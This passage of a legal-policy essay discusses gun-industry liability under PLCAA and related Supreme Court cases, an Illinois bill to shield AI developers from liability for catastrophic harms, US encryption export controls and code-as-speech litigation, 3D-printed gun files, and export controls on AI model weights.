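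The remaining exceptions cover breaches of contract or warranty, enforcement by the Attorney General, and suits against people convicted of supplying a gun for use in a serious crime. Senator Carl Levin proposed another exception, for suits against companies whose recklessness or gross negligence was a proximate cause of a death or injury. Earlier versions of the bill included his amendment, but the final act does not.

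### Why Mexico lost

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over the costs of gun violence. It pointed out that it had only one gun shop and that the defendants had made or sold most of the guns found at its crime scenes. Mexico relied on PLCAA's predicate exception, arguing that the companies had aided and abetted American dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived it. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* that PLCAA barred the suit.

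The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* quotes Justice Kagan's opinion at length. She had little doubt that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. But a company aids and abets a crime only if it takes part in the crime, wants it to happen, and tries to make it succeed.

Kagan drew several principles from earlier cases. Aiding and abetting usually concerns a specific wrongful act, so a plaintiff who accuses a company of aiding a whole category of crimes must show that its help was pervasive and systemic. Failing to stop a wrong rarely counts as aiding and abetting, unless the company had an independent duty to act. And a merchant who sells goods on the open market doesn't become an accomplice just by knowing that some of his customers will misuse them.

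Kagan's main example of innocent supply was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group's supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The companies allegedly knew this and failed to remove the accounts. Their algorithms had recommended the group's material to some users, but the Court observed that the algorithms handled it like any other content. The companies had treated the Islamic State like their more than a billion other users and had, at most, stood back and watched. The Court held that this was not aiding and abetting, even if the companies could have done more to prevent the group from using their services. Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales*, in which the morphine wholesaler had singled out one doctor for special terms.

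Mexico's strongest allegation was that the manufacturers chose to supply dealers they knew were crooked. Kagan found this implausible because the manufacturers sell to independent distributors, who sell to the dealers. Mexico had not named the crooked dealers or explained how the manufacturers would have identified them. Mexico also said that the manufacturers sold to everyone on equivalent terms, which made the case look more like *Taamneh* than *Direct Sales*.

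Kagan rejected Mexico's other allegations more quickly. Mexico complained that the manufacturers imposed too few conditions on their distributors, but this too was a failure to prevent other people's wrongs. It also objected to military-style rifles and to guns with Spanish names and images from Mexican history. Kagan replied that the AR-15 is the most popular rifle in the country and that the other guns might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. Finally, Mexico faulted the manufacturers for not using tamper-proof serial numbers, but federal law did not require them.

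Kagan's treatment of the rifles resembles the reasoning in *Sony*, because ordinary demand for a product stops a court from inferring that its maker wanted to sell to criminals. Her treatment of the dealers has a drawback, because the manufacturers benefited from not knowing which dealers were crooked, and the decision gives them no reason to find out. A manufacturer that investigated would acquire the knowledge that Mexico could not show. The legal risk of investigating may be small, however, since Kagan thought it "far from clear" that merely selling to known rogue dealers could ever be aiding and abetting.

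### State laws for the gun industry

The Court did not settle whether such sales could be enough, and it did not need to decide what counts as proximate cause. It also did not consider a company that itself breaks a law on gun sales, which is a more direct basis for applying the predicate exception than helping a dealer break one.

Two justices who joined the opinion also wrote separately. Justice Thomas suggested that a plaintiff may first need a court's finding, in another case, that the company broke the law. Otherwise a company might have to contest its criminal guilt in a civil trial, without a criminal defendant's protections. Under his reading, plaintiffs could rarely use the predicate exception, because prosecutors rarely charge manufacturers. Justice Jackson thought that Congress passed PLCAA mainly so that state and federal legislatures would set the industry's duties, and that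 Mexico was attacking practices those legislatures had declined to forbid.

Some states, including New York, have set such duties. New York City lost a suit in 2008, when the Second Circuit held that the state's general nuisance law was not a statute applicable to gun sales. In 2021 the state passed a nuisance law specifically for the gun industry. It forbids companies to knowingly or recklessly endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct in making or selling guns. It also requires reasonable controls to prevent theft and sales to traffickers, people barred from having guns, and people at risk of hurting themselves or others. A court applying this law has to ask which precautions were reasonable, much as Judge Posner did in *Aimster*.

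The industry's trade association and fourteen companies asked the federal courts to strike the law down. A three-judge panel of the Second Circuit refused in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). Because the challengers had attacked the law as a whole, they had to show that it could never validly apply. The judges could easily imagine a valid application, such as a case where a manufacturer knowingly failed to run background checks and sold a gun to someone who could not lawfully buy it, and that person then shot somebody.

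Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run PLCAA". He noted that New York allows suits over reckless conduct, while the predicate exception requires a knowing violation and proximate cause. He expected judges to dismiss suits that lacked either. His colleagues left the question for later cases, but Jacobs has the stronger argument on the text of PLCAA. If other judges agree, states will have wide freedom to decide, through laws like New York's, what precautions the industry must take, but victims will be able to sue only when a maker or seller knowingly fails to take them.

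The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal on 15 June 2026, according to its docket for *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Letitia James* (2026). The refusal leaves the law in force without approving the Second Circuit's reasoning. Three days earlier, Republican senators had introduced a bill, the SHOT Act, that would make PLCAA override state laws and rule out nuisance and negligence claims under its exceptions. It would also make plaintiffs who lose on PLCAA immunity pay the company's legal fees, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Senate GOP Colleagues Introduce Bill to Increase Protections for Firearms Industry* (2026). The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Praises SHOT Act Introduction to End Frivolous Public Nuisance Lawsuits* (2026) reports that 11 states have allowed nuisance suits against the industry.

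### Controls before the sale

Most federal controls on gun makers and sellers apply before a gun changes hands. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in guns needs a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Dealers must keep records of their sales and let the agency inspect them.

Before a sale, the buyer fills in a form and swears to be the real purchaser. The dealer then checks the buyer against a national database that Congress ordered in the Brady Act of 1993. The law bars several groups from having guns, including fugitives and people convicted of domestic violence or of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. If the check produces no answer within three business days, federal law generally lets the dealer complete the sale.

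These rules depend mostly on who the buyer is and very little on what the buyer intends. A shop assistant can apply them without judging anyone's character, and they delay most customers by only a few minutes. But a person with a clean record who is planning a murder will pass. The rules do take some account of quantity. A dealer who sells someone two or more handguns within five business days must report it to the ATF, which is a milder response to unusual orders than the conspiracy conviction Direct Sales received over its morphine sales.

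Background checks have two well-known gaps. A person with a clean record can buy a gun for someone who would fail the check, which is a crime but is hard for a dealer to detect. Federal law also does not require a check when someone who is not in the business of selling guns sells one to another resident of the same state. During the debates on PLCAA, senators proposed an amendment to close this second gap, known as the "gun show loophole", but it did not become part of the act.

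The point-of-sale rules also largely determine which lawsuits PLCAA allows. Congress gave two examples of a predicate violation, falsifying sales records and selling to prohibited buyers, and both concern these rules. A dealer who follows the rules therefore has broad protection, but a victim can sue one who knowingly breaks them.

Congress decided that checking the buyer was not enough for some weapons. The National Firearms Act of 1934 made owners register machine guns and taxed each transfer. Since 1986, federal law has barred private citizens, even those with spotless records, from owning any machine gun made after May of that year. Justice Rutledge thought that gangsters were the normal private buyers of machine guns. When most private demand for a class of goods is criminal, controlling the whole class does little harm to lawful buyers. That argument is much harder to make for the AR-15,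 whose popularity counted against Mexico's case.

### What can a product easily become?

Sellers can try to avoid a law on finished products by selling nearly finished ones. Several companies sold kits of gun parts that buyers could assemble at home. The kits had no serial numbers and the sellers ran no background checks, so the police could not trace the resulting "ghost guns".

The Gun Control Act covers more than finished guns. Its definition of a firearm includes any weapon that will, is designed to, or "may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. It also includes a weapon's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule applying this definition to some gun kits and some unfinished frames and receivers. Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court held it invalid.

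The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch's main example was a kit that the company Polymer80 sold as "Buy Build Shoot". Someone who had never seen the kit had turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Gorsuch reasoned that people often name an unfinished object after what it will become, as when a writer calls an incomplete manuscript a novel. The act also lists starter guns as weapons, although a starter gun can't fire a bullet until someone alters it.

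Under the ATF's rule, how readily something can be converted into a gun depends on factors such as the time, skill, equipment and expense required. A lump of metal that would take a skilled machinist several days to turn into a gun is much harder to convert than Polymer80's kit. Gorsuch didn't say where the line falls between them. Like the companies in New York, the challengers had attacked the whole rule, so he only had to find it valid for some products. Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought a collection of parts was not yet a weapon.

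The *VanDerStok* test depends on how little work it takes to turn a product into something the law already controls. The staple-article doctrine, as applied in *Sony*, depends instead on whether the product has a substantial lawful use, and a home-built pistol has many. The seller's intentions need not matter under *VanDerStok*, though a name like "Buy Build Shoot" can weaken the seller's case. A kit that meets the test is still legal, but its seller needs a licence and must put a serial number on it and run a background check on the buyer.

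The machine-gun laws apply a similar test to weapons that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire. They also cover parts designed solely and exclusively to convert a gun into a machine gun, a test closer to patent law's rule on components with no other substantial use. A small device called a Glock switch converts Glock's popular semi-automatic pistols in this way. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that New Jersey sued Glock in December 2024 under a law similar to New York's, arguing that the company had created a public nuisance by selling pistols that are so easy to convert. Chicago has also sued Glock, and its *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) relies on the Second Circuit's decision because Illinois has a comparable statute.

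In *VanDerStok*, ease of conversion brought an unregulated kit under the ordinary rules for guns. Glock already follows those rules, but the plaintiffs suing it say that it should also have made its pistols harder to convert. New York's law applies more directly to ghost guns. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won’t Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have used it against manufacturers of ghost gun kits. Digital files for printing guns are a step further from the finished weapon, and the federal government tried to control them as exports.

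### A shield for AI developers in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have given AI developers a protection rather like PLCAA's. The bill concerned "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

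A developer would have been exempt from liability for such a harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents, from which it could redact trade secrets. The first was a safety protocol outlining how the developer tested its models, what level of risk would make it act, and how it protected the weights from theft. The second was a report, published at release, summarising the test results and what the developer had done about any risks. The developer also had to follow the protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that stopped monitoring for misuse a month after release would apparently have kept its exemption.

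A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. It could skip the documents for a new model if it expected no material difference in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated. A developer might therefore have released a series of slightly improved models without a new report, even if the last was much more dangerous than the first.

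| | PLCAA | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gets the protection** | Licensed gun makers, importers and dealers, ammunition sellers, and trade associations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing |
| **Harm covered** | Any harm from criminal or unlawful misuse | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| **Immediate cause** | A person who misuses a gun | A person with a weapon of mass destruction, or the model acting alone |
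| **Fault that removes the protection** | Mainly negligent entrustment or a knowing breach of a gun-sales law | Intent or recklessness |
| **What the company must do first** | Hold a licence, except to sell ammunition | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release |
| **Legal effect** | Nobody may bring the suit | The developer is not liable |

SB 3444 was stricter than PLCAA on recklessness. A reckless developer would have lost its protection, but reckless gun makers keep theirs unless another exception applies, because Congress dropped Levin's amendment. A dispute over recklessness might also have had to go to trial, while PLCAA lets a company ask for dismissal at the start.

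In other respects, SB 3444 would have protected AI developers more than PLCAA protects gun companies. It had no exception for defective design, and it covered harm that a model does on its own. Congress justified PLCAA by saying that gun companies should not pay for harm "solely caused by others". When a rifle fires by itself, no criminal is to blame, and PLCAA lets the injured person sue. SB 3444 would have protected the developer in the nearest equivalent case. Its threshold was also odd, because a developer whose carelessness contributed to 99 deaths would have faced the ordinary law but could have claimed protection after one more death.

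The case for such a shield draws heavily on the arguments for PLCAA. Its supporters said that a single successful lawsuit might destroy the gun industry, and that even unsuccessful suits would make guns more expensive. An AI catastrophe could produce claims larger than any developer could pay, so AI developers' fear of ruin is at least as reasonable. A shield would also fit Jackson's view that elected legislators, who can hear from everyone affected, should decide what an industry must do. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

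Opponents of PLCAA doubted that the danger was real. Senator Jack Reed told the Senate that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 involved the gun industry. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected that no other industry had such immunity. The law seems to have affected the market. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found it increased the production and sale of handguns but made little difference to rifles and shotguns. Supporters could count this as a success, because preserving the supply of guns was one of the act's stated purposes.

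The AI bill drew sharper criticism. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies' liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on their state of mind, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought the bill would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement.

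Weil's objection is stronger. The bill still allowed suits for recklessness, which is easier to prove than intent, but it required much less of developers than federal law requires of gun sellers. The industry that PLCAA protects must hold licences, keep records and check its buyers, while SB 3444 required documents that no official had to approve. Developers also needed protection less than the gun industry did in the 1990s, because after *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, a company that merely knows some customers will misuse its product is unlikely to count as their accomplice. The bill would mainly have removed claims for negligence and defective design, in which a court asks whether the developer took reasonable precautions.

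Cutinello, who covered a hearing on the bill for the Daily Line, called it an initiative of OpenAI. Anthropic opposed the bill in April, and its head of state and local government relations described it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had taken its silence about the shield as an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints an account of her testimony from the publication Transformer.

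Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the text. The bill made publishing a protocol and a report a condition of the shield but did not otherwise require either, so without the shield almost nothing would have remained to support. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official history of Cunningham's bill, records no vote on it. On 22 May, the day of its last committee deadline, the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee, and BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action by July.

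## How did export control treat encryption software, and why was it relaxed?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the United States controlled its export much like that of weapons. Under export law, a supplier needs permission before the product leaves the country, even if no customer has done anything wrong, whereas copyright and gun cases often turn on whether a supplier is liable for a customer's wrongdoing. Between 1992 and 2000 the government loosened the permission requirement in stages, until American companies could sell strong encryption almost anywhere.

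### Encryption as a munition

The government restricted exports of encryption software because it wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher quoted a State Department official who said that such exports would help foreign intelligence targets keep vital information from the United States. He mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers as well as foreign armies.

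The Arms Export Control Act lets the President put items on the United States Munitions List, and exporters need a licence for anything on it. According to *Bernstein v. U.S.*, a 1996 ruling in the same case, the list then included all cryptographic systems and software. Someone who was unsure whether the list covered a product could ask the State Department to decide.

Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department about Snuffle, an encryption method he had developed as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had described it in an academic paper, two computer programs and a set of English instructions. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of the three. It stopped claiming that the paper needed a licence only after he sued.

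Snuffle also exposed a weakness in the list. The rules covered encryption but left out one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, because anyone could build an encryption system around a published hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to show this. His code omitted the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until a user added one. Gun-parts kits later raised the same problem, because the buyer completes the weapon.

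In practice, whether a product could be exported depended heavily on the length of its keys. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1992, the software industry and the National Security Agency (NSA) agreed that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could get quick export approval. Companies therefore often sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad.

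A fixed limit on key length allows less protection as computers improve. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of idle workstations to find a 40-bit key, the limit approved for foreign customers, in three and a half hours. By then, keys of that length offered little protection even against a student.

### From PGP to the rule of January 2000

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, or Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon appeared on the internet and reached other countries. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for a possible breach of export law and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

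Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and a computer must translate it into object code before running it. The export rules did not stop the book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption software was no longer on the munitions list, but Fromer notes in *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001) that exporters of source code still needed a licence for almost all destinations. Commerce officials judged each application on whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President,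 who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence could not challenge the decision in court.

Commerce also treated encryption more strictly than other software. Posting it on the internet counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. Encryption did not qualify for the usual exceptions for software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already available abroad. Source code was exempt in print but not on a floppy disk, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

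With the move, the administration let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they committed to developing key recovery, a system that would let officials with legal authority obtain a user's key. In September 1998 it announced that it would drop this condition for 56-bit products. It also decided to allow stronger encryption for banks, insurers, health organisations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

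The rule of 14 January 2000 removed most of the remaining restrictions. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers, and retail products to foreign governments, in all but a few embargoed countries. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The regulations still generally required a licence for every destination except Canada, as Chief Judge Boyce Martin explained in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), but the government had greatly enlarged the exceptions.

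### What remains of the controls

An exporter must still work out its product's classification under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The easiest category is mass-market products, which the public can buy without restriction and install without much help from the supplier, and whose encryption users cannot easily change. A company can usually classify such a product itself and export it without a licence, except to embargoed or heavily sanctioned destinations.

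License Exception ENC covers most other commercial encryption. It lets a company export on stated conditions without applying for a licence for each sale. For many products, the company classifies the item itself and sends BIS a list once a year. More sensitive products, including some network equipment and software that uses secret encryption methods, need a classification review. The company submits technical details to BIS and the NSA, and can generally start exporting 30 days later. It must report some of these sales twice a year, and some sales to foreign governments still require a licence.

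In 2021 the government further relaxed the rules for published source code. Authors now have to notify it only if their code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that are proprietary, or that are both unpublished and not approved by a recognised standards body.

These rules control encryption mainly through registration and reporting. Officials learn what companies are selling and can examine unusual products, but rarely prevent a sale. Companies with ordinary products face little burden, though a company that misclassifies its software can still face a penalty.

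### Is source code speech?

While the government was loosening the rules, three Americans asked the courts to strike them down. They argued that source code expresses ideas and that the First Amendment therefore protects it as speech.

The case with the clearest facts was brought by Philip Karn, an engineer. In 1994 the State Department let him export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained printed source code, but then classified a floppy disk containing the same code as a defence article. Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the code, but found that officials were restricting it because of what it could make a computer do, not because of the ideas it expressed. He also held that courts could not review the State Department's decision to put the disk on the munitions list. After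 control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court returned the case to the trial court without deciding Karn's First Amendment claim.

Bernstein had more success in May 1999, when a Ninth Circuit panel held by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction that applies before anyone speaks. Judge Fletcher, who wrote the majority opinion, relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. Source code lets them state a method exactly, and their colleagues can compile and test it.

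The government answered that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a machine. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot use source code until someone translates it. She also refused to accept that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove all protection from speech. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not give officials the power to license talking.

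Her decision was narrower than the slogan "code is speech." She expressed no opinion on object code, and she rejected the licensing scheme because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no judicial review. A scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and judicial review might have survived. Fletcher also noted that the government had not argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, a danger that might have justified a prior restraint.

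Judge Nelson dissented, and thought source code was mainly a tool. According to the case-summary site Internet Library, Judge Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive, and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code but would need a licence for the electronic version. Internet Library reports that the trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people overwhelmingly export encryption software for what it does and seldom to communicate ideas.

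The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000. Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. But he thought judges should consider the code's practical function when deciding how far the government may regulate it. Under the test he described, the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them directly and materially. National security could sometimes outweigh free speech, but the evidence before him did not settle whether it did here.

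Junger won on the principle but did not gain the right to post his programs. The January 2000 rule came out after the judges heard argument, so Martin sent the case back for the trial court to consider it.

The same rule kept the Ninth Circuit from settling Bernstein's case. Soon after Fletcher's decision, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned that it might not remain the law. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed the regulations before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back on 11 April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the case ended in 2003 without reviving Fletcher's decision.

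Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the debates after these suits established that governments can control intangible code. This is a fair description of policy, since the EAR still cover software, but the courts settled much less. *Junger* remains precedent in the Sixth Circuit, Fletcher's opinion is not binding, and no appeals court decided whether the January 2000 rules were constitutional.

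### Why did the government give way?

The lawsuits put pressure on the government, and a defeat before the larger panel could have been worse for it than changing the rules voluntarily. But the government had been relaxing the rules since 1992, and it announced the main reform in September 1999, before it knew what that panel would do. The usual explanations for the change are that foreigners could get encryption elsewhere, that nobody could stop people copying it, that the rules cost American companies too much, and that encryption protects more people than it endangers.

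Foreign availability is a strong argument against an export control when the foreign product is just as good, because the control then reduces domestic companies' sales and denies an adversary almost nothing. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. According to Hoefer, Anthropic made the same argument against the June 2026 order on its models.

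But most computer users accept whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program, even when stronger products are available, and in the 1990s much of that software was American. By weakening the export versions, the government could keep a great deal of foreign traffic readable, even if a careful spy could buy stronger encryption in Finland. Clinton's 1996 order accordingly stated that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad. It added that courts could not examine the facts about those products without exposing classified information. Foreign competition made the controls less useful over time, but officials had known about it for years before they relaxed them.

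Easy copying also doesn't explain the timing well. PGP left the United States in 1991, nearly nine years before the government let companies export strong encryption freely. Copying made it pointless to restrict an individual's disk when the book was on sale, but the rules still worked on large companies. Microsoft, for example, could not post a product anonymously, and it had offices, customers and a great deal to lose if it broke the rules.

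Those companies had a strong reason to lobby against the rules. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, estimated that the existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The institute was not neutral, since it also supported Bernstein in court, and any such estimate requires a guess about what foreigners would have bought. The order in which the government relaxed the rules is better evidence, and it suggests that officials were responding to commercial demand, because banks, insurers and online merchants got strong encryption in 1998, before the general public.

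In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a report that Congress had requested. The report concluded that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm, because encryption also prevents crime and protects the country's own networks. It recommended relaxing export controls progressively rather than abolishing them, beginning by making products with 56-bit keys easy to export.

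Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had received classified briefings, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy adequately without the classified information. This weakened the common defence that critics of the controls would change their minds if they knew what the intelligence agencies knew. As Fletcher noted, software vendors had also told the committee that they avoided criticising the process in public because they depended on the officials who ran it.

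In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed that 56-bit keys were too short to be secure. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own standard for protecting unclassified information, used keys of that length. The foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying about 90 billion keys a second. It published the design and software as a book because printed code was exempt from export control.

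A foreign government or a criminal gang could also afford such a machine. When the administration freed 56-bit products for export in September, a private group had just broken encryption of that strength. Restricting customers to weak keys exposed them to anyone who could break those keys, including people the United States had no wish to help. The risk remained after the rules were relaxed because software still supported the old export-grade keys, and in 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using them.

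Commercial cost and the protection of ordinary users together best explain why the government relaxed the controls. Both arguments predated 1999, but the growth of internet banking and shopping had made them much stronger and had given rich companies the same interest as privacy campaigners. The government still saw criminals' use of encryption as a problem, and along with the new export policy it proposed $80 million for an FBI centre that would help investigators deal with encrypted evidence. It was moving from restricting the product to improving its ability to investigate particular suspects.

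### Files that print guns

Files for printing guns are as easy to copy as encryption software, but the government has kept stricter control of them. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the company that it might have violated arms export rules. The company took down the files, and in 2015 it sued.

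In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let Defense Distributed resume publishing its files for 3D-printing guns while the case continued. Two of the three judges thought the public interest in national security outweighed the harm of temporarily restricting speech, and they did not decide whether the files were speech. In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to permit publication. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that New Jersey's attorney general then ordered the company to stop, and the state's legislature made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. Other states went to court to block the settlement.

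In January 2020 the federal government moved many ordinary firearms from the munitions list to the EAR, as it had done with encryption in 1996. The EAR normally do not apply to published information, but the new rules made an exception for files posted online that are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a gun, frame or receiver. Posting such a file where foreigners can download it generally requires a licence, even if many copies are already in circulation.

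Like the Supreme Court's later test for gun kits in *VanDerStok*, this provision depends on how much work remains for the user. It covers a file that needs only a printer and some plastic, but not a history of the Liberator or a drawing that a machinist would have to interpret. Fletcher's main reply to the government in *Bernstein* was that people write source code for other people to read and must translate it before a machine can use it. That reply does not apply to the provision, because a file that is ready for the printer is closer to object code, on which she expressed no view.

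The commercial and security arguments for relaxing controls on encryption are much weaker for printable guns. Banks do not need them, and one person's ability to print a pistol does not make other people's communications or savings safer. The arguments from foreign availability and easy copying apply almost equally to both technologies, so the different treatment suggests that governments seldom relax controls for these two reasons unless a large lawful interest also favors it.

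New Jersey's law has revived the question of whether code is protected speech. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law, and the Third Circuit ruled against them on 12 February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause held that the First Amendment covers code only when the use that a law restricts involves expressing ideas, so purely functional code gets no protection. Courts must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates.

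Krause rejected Martin's comparison with a musical score because music is always expressive, whereas code can perform a task without conveying anything. The capacity to communicate is not enough, she argued, since robbing a bank is also a good way to teach bank robbery. That example is less convincing than it looks, because New Jersey's rule on files punishes people for distributing instructions, which is closer to distributing a manual for bank robbers. Her comparison with aeronautical charts is better. Courts have treated the charts as products, like a compass, because pilots rely on them as tools even though they convey information.

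The court did not decide whether gun files are functional. The complaint listed many kinds of file without explaining which ones the law prohibited or what ideas they expressed. The ban plainly did not cover some of them, such as text files about federal gun laws. The trial judge had invited the company to add details, but it declined. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling may even improve technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if they can show it is expressive.

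In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment protects communicative code in itself or only code that shows further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey at first chose not to respond. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Court then told it to do so by 26 October, a request that requires the interest of only one justice. If the Court takes the case, it could resolve the disagreement between *Junger* and the Third Circuit, though the complaint contains little information about how the files work.

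## Can export control reach an AI model that people use over the internet?

Export control suited encryption software because a foreign customer received a copy of the program. A customer who uses an AI model remotely gets no copy, so the export could be the weights, access to the running model, or each answer. A control on weights applies when a developer sends its model to a foreign data centre, but not when ordinary users reach it over the internet. A control on access requires permission before a foreigner can use the model at all. Under a control on answers, the developer's duties depend on what the model writes and who reads it.

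### Weights

Weights are the easiest to treat as an export, because they are a file that someone can copy, send or steal. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with advanced chips but also added a classification for weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, the government's list of items whose export may need a licence. The classification covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A developer could therefore publish a model's weights, but would have needed authorisation to send unpublished ones to a single foreign customer.

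A developer can count training operations before anyone has tested what the model can do, so the threshold is easy to apply. But it measures the size of the training run, which is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the first compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which included 4E091. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) incorrectly says that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* incorrectly says that it was rescinded in May 2025. The confusion may come from the press release, one version of which said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission and another that it had "initiated" one.

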